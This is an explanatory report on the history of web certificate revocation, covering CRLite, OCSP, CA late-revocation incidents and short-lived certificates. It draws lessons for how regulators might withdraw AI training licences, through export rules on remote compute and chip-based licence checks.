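Larisch and colleagues designed CRLite so that others could check its filters. The aggregator would publish a signed record of the revocation lists and other evidence behind each filter, and anyone could use this to rebuild the filter and compare the two. Rebuilding takes a powerful computer, so few users would do it, but a researcher or a rival company could. Mozilla has published the code for its aggregator, and the certificate logs are public.

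An audit of the filter can't detect a fault in the browser. When Mozilla rebuilt Firefox for Android, it forgot to start the service that OneCRL needed. OneCRL did not work in the new app until version 83, according to Tenable's *CVE-2020-26957*, an entry in a database of security flaws. Users would have noticed nothing unusual, because a browser without a revocation list still opens websites normally.

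### Software outside the browser

Many programs make encrypted connections without a browser, for example to download updates or exchange data between servers. On Linux, according to Ochtman's *Upki*, these programs generally don't check for revocation, while Windows and macOS provide a system service for doing so. A cloud operator's automated systems would often be programs of this kind.

In the eMudhra incident, browser makers quickly blocked the affected intermediate certificates, but other software had no way to reject only those. According to the upki project, operators of that software had to wait for system updates that removed the root certificates above the intermediates, and spent considerable effort protecting their applications in the meantime.

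Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is funding upki, which gives these programs access to Mozilla's CRLite filters. Upki downloads the filters several times a day and keeps one copy for the whole machine. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* that Ubuntu 26.10 uses upki to make curl, a common download tool, refuse revoked certificates, and that support for the OpenSSL encryption library is due in version 27.04. In November 2026 upki still covered only website certificates. Its developers planned to add OneCRL's data next, which would let other software block a CA certificate like eMudhra's without waiting for a system update.

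## Delay, privacy and the shutdown of OCSP, 2012 to 2025

CRLite allowed Firefox to stop sending most of its OCSP queries in 2025. The queries caused less delay by then, but they were still as much of a privacy problem as before.

### How long a status check took

Firefox waited for the CA's reply before it finished opening a connection, so a slow reply delayed the page. In 2012 Stark and colleagues measured a median wait of 291 milliseconds (ms). Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, in *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, found a median of only 19 ms in the summer of 2015. They timed 41 million lookups in 56 days of traffic, recorded where the University of California, Berkeley connects to the internet.

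The researchers credit the improvement to content delivery networks (CDNs), companies such as Akamai that keep copies of files around the world so that users can fetch them from a nearby machine. CDNs can serve OCSP replies because the replies are reusable, and CDNs answered 94% of the Berkeley queries. Only 39% of the responders used a CDN, but those responders handled the popular certificates. The researchers also sent their own queries about certificates from the thousand most popular websites. The median response time was similar, at 22 ms, but 22% of the replies took more than 150 ms.

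Mozilla's figure of 350 ms also dates from 2015, so CDNs can't explain the whole difference. Much of the rest probably comes from how the researchers measured. They timed each lookup at the edge of Berkeley's fast campus network, starting when a computer opened its connection to the responder, which left out the trip across the campus and the time spent finding the responder's address. Firefox's users include people on slow home connections far from any CDN. Mozilla's 2025 finding that OCSP queries delayed connections by a median of 100 ms is probably a better guide to what they experienced.

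Zhu and colleagues thought that a browser could hide most of the delay by sending the OCSP query while it was still setting up the encrypted connection. Setup took 242 ms at the median, so the reply would nearly always arrive in time. Insufficient Coffee reports that in a 2020 trial in Firefox's test version, CRLite, which does the lookup on the user's own device, was faster than OCSP about 99% of the time. In half of the cases where OCSP was faster, the difference was less than 40 ms.

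The medians also don't show some very long waits. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 41 million Berkeley lookups took between five seconds and eight minutes, but that could still be tens of thousands of lookups.

Only 0.3% of the Berkeley queries returned "revoked". Of the ten revoked certificates queried most often, seven were expired certificates for signing Windows software and three belonged to web addresses that no longer worked. The researchers suspected that old programs were still trying to reach discontinued services. None of this points to an attack, but a competent attacker would have blocked the query and left no trace in the data.

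### What a status request reveals

An OCSP request contains the certificate's serial number and two hashes that identify the CA, but not the website's name. However, the CA knows which site it issued each serial number to, and other people can look up most serial numbers in the public certificate logs. The CA also sees the user's internet address and the time of the request, so it can learn that someone at that address connected to, say, a clinic's website on Tuesday evening. It can't see which pages the person read, and if the certificate covers several websites, it can't tell which one the person visited. A CDN that answers for the CA sees the same information.

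Anyone else on the network path could usually see it too, because computers normally sent these requests unencrypted. They did so because an encrypted connection would have required checking the status server's own certificate first, which could mean sending another query to the same server. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) points out that a powerful eavesdropper could get a good idea of which addresses were visiting which websites by watching the traffic of just a couple of large CAs. Ordinary encrypted connections also expose the website's name when they open, but Ristić thinks a government agency would find that harder to collect.

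Zhu and colleagues were less worried, because computers save OCSP replies and reuse them. On an average day, they saw about 30 million encrypted connections at Berkeley and only 0.7 million OCSP requests, roughly one for every 40 connections. This ratio probably overstates how much saved replies protect privacy. Chrome had stopped checking most certificates online, so many of those connections would never have produced a request, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate these from connections that used a saved reply. Saved replies also hide only repeat visits, so the first visit to the clinic's website would still send a request.

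Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no records of who had asked about which certificate. Its executive director, Aas, explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that this wasn't enough, because a CA could keep the information by accident or a government could legally compel the CA to collect it. A CA that keeps no records has no past ones to hand over to a court, but a court could order it to start recording, and the requests would still contain the same information. Users would have no way to notice. A CA's promise to keep no records also doesn't stop anyone else who can read the traffic from recording it.

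A cloud operator that asked an AI registry about one licence at a time would likewise reveal to the registry, and to anyone able to read the traffic, when a developer was about to start a training run. The operator could avoid this by downloading the whole list.

### Apple's slow server, November 2020

Apple used OCSP for programs as well as websites. A developer who distributes Mac software outside Apple's App Store signs it with a certificate from Apple. When someone opened such a program, the Mac checked Apple's status server to see whether Apple had revoked the developer's certificate. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020), Macs had apparently once relied on a local list, which Apple updated at most once every couple of weeks. With online checks, Apple could block malicious software within minutes.

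On November 12, 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, Mac users around the world found that programs from other companies opened very slowly or not at all. The trouble lasted several hours. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) collects reports from users, including the developer Jeff Johnson, who had restarted his computer without success. Johnson traced the problem to a background process that was trying to reach ocsp.apple.com. When he blocked the connection, his programs opened.

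macOS used soft-fail, so a Mac that was offline skipped the check and opened the program. But Apple's server wasn't offline. According to *Does Apple really log every app you run?* (2020), Macs could still reach it, but it had become extremely slow, and they kept waiting for a reply instead of giving up. CryptoHack's *macos ocsp disaster* gives the same explanation and blames the load from millions of people upgrading to Big Sur.

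Apple gave a somewhat different cause. It told the news site iPhone in Canada (*Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*) that a wrong setting on its servers had interfered with Macs' ability to save OCSP replies, and that an unrelated CDN fault had made things worse. Macs that can't save replies have to keep requesting new ones, so both explanations could be right. Apple fixed the problem on its servers by letting Macs keep replies for longer.

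A verifier can't distinguish a slow reply from one that will never come, so soft-fail needs a deadline after which the verifier stops waiting and proceeds. On that day the Macs' deadline was either missing or far too long. A cloud operator would also need a deadline for replies from its licence registry, whether its rule was to refuse or allow the work when no reply came.

Many users got their Macs working again by editing a system file to block certificate status queries. An attacker on the network would also block these queries to get a revoked certificate accepted. CryptoHack expected many people to leave the block in place, since their Macs seemed to work fine without the check.

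### The privacy complaint

The same day, Paul (2020) published an essay claiming that macOS sent Apple a unique identifier for every program a person ran. The essay spread widely, but the claim was partly wrong. *Does Apple really log every app you run?* decoded the request that a Mac sent when Firefox was opened and found the serial number of Mozilla's developer certificate. Mozilla's email program, Thunderbird, used the same certificate, so the request identified the developer, not the program.

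For some developers this makes little difference. The digital-rights group EFF gave the example of the Tor Project, which makes almost nothing for ordinary users except the Tor Browser, a program for browsing anonymously. Anyone who saw a request about the Tor Project's certificate could be fairly sure that the user was opening that browser. The requests were unencrypted, so the user's internet provider, Akamai (which hosted the service for Apple) and anyone listening in on a café's Wi-Fi could see them.

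Apple responded within days. It said that the checks had never included a user's Apple ID or the identity of the device, that it had stopped logging IP addresses, and that it would remove any it had already collected. It also promised that over the following year it would introduce an encrypted protocol for the checks, strong protection against server failures, and a setting to let users opt out.

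By March 2023 Apple had added encryption. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does Ventura check an app's security?* (2023) reproduces a system log in which a Mac contacts the status server over an encrypted connection. The loop that had kept OCSP unencrypted was evidently avoidable, at least for a company that controls both the server and the software that contacts it. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading the request, but Apple still receives it.

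Apple never provided the opt-out. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) found that Apple had removed all three promises from its support page that September. It quotes Johnson, who asked why anyone should believe Apple about the logging when "it's impossible for us to verify this from the outside". Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* still describes online certificate checks and says that Apple doesn't log the addresses. That may well be true, but users can't check it.

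### Making OCSP optional

Until 2024 the CA/Browser Forum's rules required CAs to run OCSP for their website certificates. Dickson and Clements, of Google's Chrome team, proposed to change this in a ballot, *SC-63*. They argued that OCSP exposed people's browsing history, caused frequent incidents and cost a great deal to run reliably. They also considered requiring websites to staple, but in February 2023 only about 0.06% of certificates had the Must-Staple mark, and about 8% of connections in a test version of Firefox came with a stapled reply. Stapling would also have kept everyone dependent on the CAs' responders.

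The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional and CRLs compulsory from March 2024, and exempted certificates that last only a few days. A CA must publish a new CRL within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even without new revocations, it must publish one every seven days, or every four if some of its certificates have no OCSP address. Twenty-eight CAs voted for the ballot, as did Google, Mozilla and Apple. One CA, Certinomis, voted against it.

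The web had returned to its oldest revocation method, the certificate revocation list, although browsers would mostly get the lists' contents in sets pushed to them. Software that read a list directly could still rely on a saved copy for up to ten days.

Thayer (2023) objected in *Discussion Period Begins* that plenty of software still relied on OCSP, judging by the amount of traffic. Dickson and Clements replied that no software developers had raised concerns since they first presented the idea in October 2022. The lack of complaints isn't very reassuring, since the people who maintain an old VPN or payment system may not follow the CA/Browser Forum's discussions. Thayer also pointed out that a CA could split its lists so finely that each covered a single website. Downloading such a list would reveal which site the user was visiting, just as an OCSP request does.

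Microsoft had endorsed the ballot, but its own rules for the CAs that Windows trusts were the one remaining obstacle because they still required an OCSP address in every website certificate. Microsoft told the Forum that it would not make OCSP optional yet "due to platform constraints". In February 2024 it still had no timeline for a change (Bakliwal, 2024, *Microsoft CA/B Forum F2F 61*).

Microsoft relaxed its rules in October 2024, as Ristić confirms. Sokol's *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation* (2024) announced that from about November 1 a CA could use OCSP, CRLs or both. It said that if a certificate had no OCSP address, its revocation list should be smaller than 10 MB, so that Windows users would still be protected after a mass revocation. The largest list that Liu and colleagues found in 2015 was more than seven times that size, so some CAs would have to split their lists.

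### Let's Encrypt turns off its responders

Let's Encrypt had been waiting for Microsoft. In July 2024, Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service* said that it would set a date as soon as Microsoft dropped the requirement. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* followed in December with a timetable:

| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| January 30 | Refuse requests for Must-Staple certificates, except from accounts that had already obtained one |
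| May 7 | Refuse all Must-Staple requests, including renewals, and leave the OCSP address out of new certificates |
| August 6 | Turn off the OCSP responders |

Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted 90 days, so by August 6 every certificate with an OCSP address had expired. Must-Staple had to end before the responders were turned off. Otherwise, websites with certificates marked Must-Staple would have had no reply to staple, and Firefox would have refused to open them. Let's Encrypt also said that most browsers had never supported the mark, and that popular web servers still handled stapling badly enough to risk taking sites down. Since it had issued nearly all the marked certificates, its decision more or less ended Must-Staple on the web.

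Aas reports that Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in early 2025. Helme had obtained a similar figure from him of 83 billion a week. The CDN answered about 87% of these from saved copies, which left about 18,000 a second for Let's Encrypt's own servers. Akamai had donated the CDN service for ten years.

Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for the shutdown, but OCSP had leaked the same information throughout the ten years that Let's Encrypt ran it. By 2025 the rules no longer required OCSP, and browser makers could get the same revocations from the CRLs that Let's Encrypt had published since 2022. Ristić puts more weight on the cost of running a service that, in his view, made nobody safer.

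The shutdown seems to have mattered less for browsers than for other software. Let's Encrypt reassured operators, correctly, that most programs using OCSP "fail open", but those that don't also read CRLs will now accept a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate without warning.

Later that August, Mozilla turned off OCSP in Firefox 142 for domain-validated certificates. These are the ordinary kind, for which the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain.

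### Who still uses OCSP

Some CAs have taken longer. Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, postponed its removal of OCSP to May 1, 2026, after customers asked for more time (*October 2025*, 2025). The Greek academic CA HARICA (2026) stopped putting OCSP addresses in new website certificates by default on March 2, 2026, but allows exceptions case by case. It expects to close its OCSP service by May 4, 2027, and advises customers with old systems that depend on OCSP to make sure those systems can read CRLs. In its 2026 instructions to customers, DigiCert still says that revocations go into both CRLs and OCSP.

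Browsers still use OCSP in a few cases, such as Chrome's setting for companies and Apple's fallback for CAs with too many revocations to list. Chrome no longer accepts stapled OCSP replies as a way to deliver the timestamps that prove a certificate is in the public logs. DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, says that fewer than one in ten million connections relied on this, and expects support for OCSP to keep shrinking. Macs still check developers' certificates online when people open programs.

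Ristić expects OCSP to survive mainly in private systems, where one organisation controls both the software that checks certificates and the server that reports their status. That organisation could require a fresh reply for every check and make sure the server could provide one. A licence registry with a handful of cloud operators would be closer to that situation than to the public web.

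## Late revocations and shorter certificates, 2020 to 2026

Revocation lists, OCSP and pushed sets can report a revocation only after the CA has revoked the certificate. CAs that have had to revoke thousands of certificates at once have often missed the deadline, because revoking them breaks their customers' websites. The industry is now shortening certificate lifetimes to rely less on revocation.

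### Let's Encrypt asks for an exemption

On February 29, 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked CAA records, in which a domain's owner names the CAs that may issue certificates for it. When a certificate covered several domains, Let's Encrypt had sometimes rechecked the record for only one of them. The bug potentially affected about 3 million certificates, 2.6% of Let's Encrypt's active total, and the CA had until 03:00 UTC on March 5 to revoke them.

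The bug probably did little harm. A certificate would have been wrongly issued only if a domain's owner had banned Let's Encrypt after it approved the domain, and someone had then requested another certificate within about a month. In *Let's Encrypt*, a thread in Mozilla's bug tracker, the CA's director (posting as jaas) asked browser makers for an exemption. Mozilla answered that it did not grant exceptions, and that the CA had to decide whether revoking on time would do more harm than revoking late.

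Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 certificates by the deadline, 56% of the total. It gave priority to 445 for domains whose records forbade it to issue certificates. It left the other 1,336,893 in force, and its scans showed that websites were still using about 65% of them. Let's Encrypt feared that visitors who met error pages on so many sites would look up how to get past them. The top Google result for Firefox's error message advised switching off the OCSP check, and few people would have switched it back on.

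This was a reasonable fear, but Let's Encrypt acknowledged that it would apply whenever a CA had to revoke millions of certificates, including after a serious security failure. Over the next 12 weeks, Let's Encrypt checked twice a week for certificates that owners had replaced, and revoked them. By May 29, all the affected certificates had either been revoked or expired at the end of their 90-day lifetime.

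Let's Encrypt concluded that most website owners would never be able to respond to incidents around the clock. It proposed a way for a CA to tell a website's software to replace a certificate early. This became ACME Renewal Information (ARI), an addition to ACME, the protocol that many websites use to obtain certificates automatically.

### DigiCert and the restraining order

In July 2024, DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates because it had broken a rule for checking who controls a domain. The certificates belonged to 6,807 customers, according to heise's *DigiCert*. DigiCert customers can prove control of a domain by adding a random value to its entries in the DNS, the internet's address directory. In one version of this test, the value forms part of a new name under the domain and must begin with an underscore so that it can't match the name of a real site. DigiCert (2024)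 found that one part of its system, which it had begun rebuilding in 2019, had been leaving the underscore out. The rules still required revocation, although the value contained at least 150 random bits, which made an accidental match practically impossible.

DigiCert told customers it could not grant extensions. According to the timeline in Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company reported the problem publicly at 02:17 UTC on July 29 and took another 20 hours to identify the certificates and alert their owners. It counted the 24 hours from that alert. Some customers mistook the email for a phishing attempt, and others never saw it.

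One customer, Alegeus Technologies, went to court to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates. Alegeus runs payment systems for health benefits and used the certificates on websites for hundreds of clients. According to the court filing quoted in *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), its contracts generally required it to give those clients much more than 24 hours' notice of such a change. On July 30 a US district court in Utah granted a temporary restraining order, which barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates for up to seven days to give the court time to consider the matter properly. DigiCert received the order about three and a half hours before the deadline.

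Within an hour, DigiCert decided to give every customer until August 3. The order covered only Alegeus, but operators of critical infrastructure had also warned that they couldn't replace their certificates in time. DigiCert tried to separate these customers from the ones who were just slow. So many customers then claimed exceptional circumstances that DigiCert gave up sorting them, and most of its customers got the delay whether or not they had a good reason. DigiCert finished revoking the certificates on the evening of August 3, about five days after the alert.

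The court never decided whether DigiCert had the right to revoke. Alegeus's main contract said it was the entire agreement and had no relevant clause on revocation. DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had also accepted terms that allowed revocation, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) notes that the court had not received all the contract documents. The two companies reached an agreement on August 1.

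Alegeus had a good case that the delay was harmless. The danger was that a stranger might have obtained a certificate for someone else's domain, but Alegeus had confirmed by suing that these certificates were its own, as a reader commented under *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*. The post itself argues more broadly that a company that can't replace a certificate within a day won't be able to do so after someone publishes its private key either.

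The CA/Browser Forum's slides call such court orders "an existential threat". They suggest requiring CAs to contest the orders and publishing the names of customers who seek them. A participant in the DigiCert thread thought DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have left Alegeus no time to reach a judge, but it would also have broken its clients' websites without warning. A regulator suspending an AI licence would also have to choose whether to give notice, and the developer would probably have far more money at stake than Alegeus did.

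### Entrust's broken promises

Entrust, another large CA, took much longer. In March 2024 it learned that 26,668 of its EV certificates lacked a required link to its statement of practices. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust argued that the omission had no effect on security, kept issuing certificates without the link, and proposed changing the rule. It agreed to revoke the certificates only after strong criticism from Mozilla's community and others.

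The deadline for revocation was five days, but Van Brouwershaven (2024) reported in *Entrust* that 944 customer accounts had to replace certificates, mostly by hand. By May 1, only 55% of the certificates had expired or been added to a revocation list. Later that month 8,580 remained, 69% of them held by JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Bank of America, and by early June the number had fallen to nine.

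Many of the customers' reasons concerned their own procedures. One bank had frozen all changes to its systems until April 2 and expected to need at least three months. Another customer had promised its own clients 90 days' notice. Entrust also had no reliable way to tell whether a customer had installed a new certificate on all its servers, so it generally waited for the customer's confirmation before revoking the old one.

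After similar delays in 2020, Entrust had promised to plan for revocation within the 24-hour and five-day limits. Mozilla (2024) thought the new incidents were relatively minor at first but that Entrust's response had made them considerably worse. It demanded a detailed report by June 7.

On June 27, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a date that autumn, later set at November 11. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments but did not mention late revocation by name. On July 31, the day after DigiCert extended its own deadline, Mozilla announced a similar cut-off of November 30. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new promises were not meaningfully different from the ones it had made in 2020 and broken.

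Mozilla's list marks nine of 22 Entrust incidents as involving delayed revocation. These delays were clearly a large part of the case against the company, though its broken promises seem to have counted for more than any single delay. Both browser makers continued to accept certificates that Entrust had issued before the cut-off dates, because they didn't want to disrupt the websites using them. Entrust had delayed revocations out of a similar concern for its customers.

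### Who suffers the outage

When a CA revokes certificates on time, it causes immediate trouble for the companies that pay it. It benefits visitors to those companies' websites, who pay the CA nothing and usually don't know which CA a site uses. Unless a browser maker intervenes, the CA has more to lose by offending its customers than by missing the deadline.

Browser makers can threaten to stop trusting a CA, but that is a drastic penalty for a late revocation. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it couldn't waive the rules, that DigiCert was in the best position to weigh the risks, and that a delay would not by itself lead to enforcement. Browsers continued to trust DigiCert, which afterwards declined to promise that it would never delay again.

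The faults in these cases were technical errors by the CAs, with little sign that anyone could have exploited them, so they don't show that CAs are slow to revoke certificates after a key is stolen. Let's Encrypt dealt with the 445 most worrying certificates on time. But a customer with a change freeze or a 90-day notice clause would have the same difficulty in a real emergency.

### Mozilla's 2025 rules

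Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* announced a new policy, in force from March 15, 2025, that focused on delayed revocation. The policy keeps the same deadlines but requires CAs to explain them to customers and, as Wilson (2025) notes in *Mozilla News*, to include in their contracts an explicit duty to cooperate with the deadlines. A customer in Alegeus's position would find it harder to argue that it had never agreed to a quick revocation.

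Mozilla also required every CA that issues website certificates to have a complete plan for mass revocation by September 1, 2025. An outside assessor must review the plan. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) extended a similar duty, with regular testing, to the whole industry from December 1. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) aligned Mozilla's requirement with the Forum's.

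*MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, 2024) dropped Mozilla's earlier proposals to track the domains involved in late revocations and to require signed statements from customers. DigiCert had supported limiting the lifetime of future certificates for domains whose owners missed a deadline. That would have made customers who caused delays bear some of the consequences, whereas the final policy puts nearly all the duties on the CA.

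A CA with an excellent plan can still break thousands of websites if their owners replace certificates by hand. After its own incident, DigiCert said that the vast majority of organisations still did so. It promised to support ARI, but another participant pointed out that this would do little for customers without automation. Shorter lifetimes put more pressure on these customers to automate, because a company can hardly replace every certificate by hand every few weeks.

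### Certificates that expire in days

In 2011, in a passage that APNIC quotes, Adam Langley had proposed replacing revocation with certificates that would last only a few days. The website would keep the same key and automatically download a new certificate before the old one expired. To withdraw a certificate, the CA would stop renewing it. Browsers wouldn't have to check for revocation, and nobody would notice if the CA's servers were down for six hours.

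The industry is moving slowly in that direction. The maximum lifetime for new website certificates, now 200 days, will fall to 47 days on March 15, 2029, under a change Apple proposed. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says the CA will cut its own maximum from 90 days to 45 by February 2028.

Since January 2026, any website owner has been able to get a certificate from Let's Encrypt that lasts only 160 hours, just under a week. These certificates are optional for ordinary websites, and *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* says that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many owners haven't fully automated their renewals. Let's Encrypt does require the short lifetime for certificates that cover a numerical internet address instead of a domain name, because these addresses change hands more often.

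Short-lived certificates are exempt from the revocation deadlines, so the CA doesn't have to provide any revocation information for them. Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* says its six-day certificates would contain no address for a CRL or an OCSP responder.

If DigiCert's 83,267 certificates had been of this kind, it would not have had to revoke them within 24 hours. The last would have expired within 160 hours of DigiCert correcting its checks, less than two days longer than the revocation actually took. The websites would also already have been renewing their certificates automatically. A customer who wanted to keep a certificate would have needed a court to order the CA to issue a new one, because the old one would soon have expired even if the CA did nothing.

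### Outages and exposure

Short-lived certificates still depend on the CA, but the website has days to reach it. Let *V* be how long each certificate is valid, and *R* the time between renewals. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing its 160-hour certificates every two to three days, so take *V* = 160 hours and *R* = 72 hours.

Suppose a website receives a certificate at hour 0 that expires at hour 160, and plans to renew it at hour 72. If the CA's servers fail just before the renewal, the website still has 88 hours to get a new certificate, and its visitors notice nothing if the servers recover in time. This is the worst moment for an outage to begin, so any outage of up to *V* − *R* is harmless.

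If the CA decides to withdraw the holder's access immediately after issuing a certificate, the holder can use that certificate for the full 160 hours. If it decides just before the next renewal, the holder has 88 hours left. The average for a decision at a random time is 124 hours, but a holder who expects to lose access can renew early and start a fresh 160 hours, so the exposure window is *V*.

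| Valid for (*V*) | Renewed every (*R*) | Longest harmless outage (*V* − *R*) | Longest access after withdrawal (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| 160 hours | 96 hours | 64 hours | 160 hours |
| 160 hours | 72 hours | 88 hours | 160 hours |
| 160 hours | 24 hours | 136 hours | 160 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |

Renewing certificates more often lets a website survive a longer outage without lengthening the exposure window, but it makes more work for the CA. To shorten the window, the CA has to issue shorter-lived certificates. The window can never be shorter than the outage the system is meant to survive, so if websites must get through a three-day CA failure, a withdrawn holder could also keep its access for three days or more.

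The calculation assumes that renewal works as soon as the CA's servers are running, which isn't always true. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, expects websites to renew after about four days. Software that tries once a day would then have about three chances to renew the certificate before it expired, compared with about thirty for a 90-day certificate renewed at 60 days. Ristić thinks website owners will need staff at weekends. Visitors whose computers have the wrong date could also have trouble, although he hasn't seen complaints about this recently.

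### Huston's objection

In his April 2026 article for APNIC, Geoff Huston doubts that the shorter lifetimes will achieve much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes. He considers 45 days practically equivalent to 90, and thinks seven days may be little better than 45. In his view, a browser needs to check whether a certificate can be trusted at the moment of use, and neither expiry nor the existing revocation methods make that possible.

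He is right about attacks that are over in minutes, which no certificate lifetime measured in days can stop. But some attacks last much longer, such as the mass interception after the DigiNotar break-in, which ran from August 4 to August 29, 2011. If browsers had refused any certificate with a lifetime of more than 160 hours, every false certificate issued by July 19, when the CA discovered the break-in, would have expired by July 26, nine days before the interception began. A 45-day limit would indeed have helped very little, since even a certificate issued on July 10, the date of the first false one, would have lasted until August 24, five days before the interception ended.

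The stronger argument for certificate lifetimes of 45 or 47 days is that they push website owners to automate, which would let CAs revoke on time without causing so many outages. CAs also recheck who controls each domain more often, and revoked certificates drop off the lists sooner. The certificates still need revocation, because a thief could otherwise use a stolen key for up to six weeks.

Certificates lasting a few days, which Langley had suggested, were already available when Huston published his article saying that, to his knowledge, nobody had taken up the idea. Let's Encrypt had been offering them to everyone for three months, and Ristić reports that Google Trust Services lets customers choose a lifetime as short as one day. The idea is older than Langley's post. A reader of Huston's article recalled that in the late 1990s the CA VeriSign issued 48-hour certificates for mobile phones,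 renewed every 24 hours, because the phones couldn't handle revocation lists.

Huston also described Firefox as checking certificates by OCSP, though Mozilla had by then switched OCSP off for most certificates. His test with a revoked certificate exposed a real failure in Firefox, but the cause must be either CRLite or the data in the copy of the browser he tested.

When CRLite works, revocation can protect users sooner than a six-day expiry. CAs must publish a revocation within 24 hours and Firefox updates every 12 hours, so most Firefox users should be safe within about two days. They could therefore be safer with a 90-day certificate that the CA revokes promptly than with a 160-hour certificate that it leaves to expire. The 160-hour certificate is much safer for the many programs that never check for revocation.

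## What AI licensing proposals say about withdrawing a licence, 2023 to 2026

As of December 2026, no international body licenses AI training runs. The nearest thing in force is American export law, which since November has required licences for some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The US government can withdraw those licences at any time, but the regulations contain little about how anyone else would find out. Researchers have also designed licences that an AI chip would check for itself. Most of these would expire quickly, so nobody would have to send the chip notice of a withdrawal.

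### The American rule on remote computing power

For years, a data centre outside the United States could legally rent a Chinese company access to chips that nobody could ship to that company without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls on commercial technology, decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

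The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that exemption on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

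Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. An operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres, because BIS counts the centres together.

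The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

This resembles an AI licence in that a company needs official permission before it supplies computing power. But the exporter or data centre operator holds the permission, not the AI developer that rents the chips. BIS is also mainly concerned with who controls the customer, whereas an AI licence would depend on whether the developer had taken the required safety steps.

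Operators must check their customers, including any indirect owners. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, had already made a similar check a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. Both checks establish who the customer is, but neither requires asking a registry whether the customer's licence is still in force.

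### How BIS can withdraw an export licence

The new rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, but not Part 750, which covers the withdrawal of licences. The ordinary terms therefore presumably apply to the new data centre licences too. Those terms appear in *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An export licence generally lasts four years, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it "in whole or in part, without notice".

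Although that sentence mentions only exports and reexports, *Protective administrative measures*, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), applies the same powers to "all licenses", which would include one that an operator needs because its customers have changed. BIS can also issue temporary denial orders, which restrict a party's export dealings for a limited time.

If BIS intends to deny a licence application, it must give its reasons in writing and allow the applicant 20 days to respond. It can suspend an existing licence without first giving the holder time to respond. A regulator with this power would avoid the position DigiCert was in when Alegeus used the hours before a revocation to get a court order.

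"Without notice" probably means without advance warning, since a holder can't comply with a suspension it hasn't heard about. It is less clear how other companies would learn of the suspension. The holder must inform the other parties to a deal, in writing, of the licence conditions that apply to them, and BIS can require it to collect their acknowledgements. Part 750 has no similar procedure for telling them about a suspension. The holder might not want to tell a supplier that had seen the genuine licence, and the supplier could keep relying on it until the holder or BIS did so.

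BIS can stop a shipment of physical goods at any stage, and if the goods are already on their way, it can order the carrier to unload them at a port or bring them back. It can't recall computing power once a developer has used it.

BIS also treats a licence as void from the day of issue if the applicant obtained it with false or misleading information. If BIS issued a licence in January and discovered in June that the application was false, a supplier that checked the licence in March would have found it in good standing, although legally it had never been valid. An AI registry with a similar rule would need to record both the date from which the licence was invalid and the date on which verifiers could first have known. Otherwise an investigator couldn't distinguish an operator that ignored a withdrawal from one that the developer had deceived.

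### Cloud operators and chips as verifiers

In the 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues, the cloud operator checks the licence. This check works with existing chips, and an operator could act within minutes of hearing about a suspension. But it gives the authority little protection if the operator would rather keep the customer than enforce the suspension, or if the developer owns the data centre.

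Other researchers want the chip itself to check the licence. Aarne and colleagues, in a January 2024 report for the think tank CNAS, called this permission an operating licence. The same year, Kulp and colleagues called a similar mechanism "offline licensing", because the chip can check a licence without contacting anyone. With this design, a company that owns its chips still needs regular outside permission to use them.

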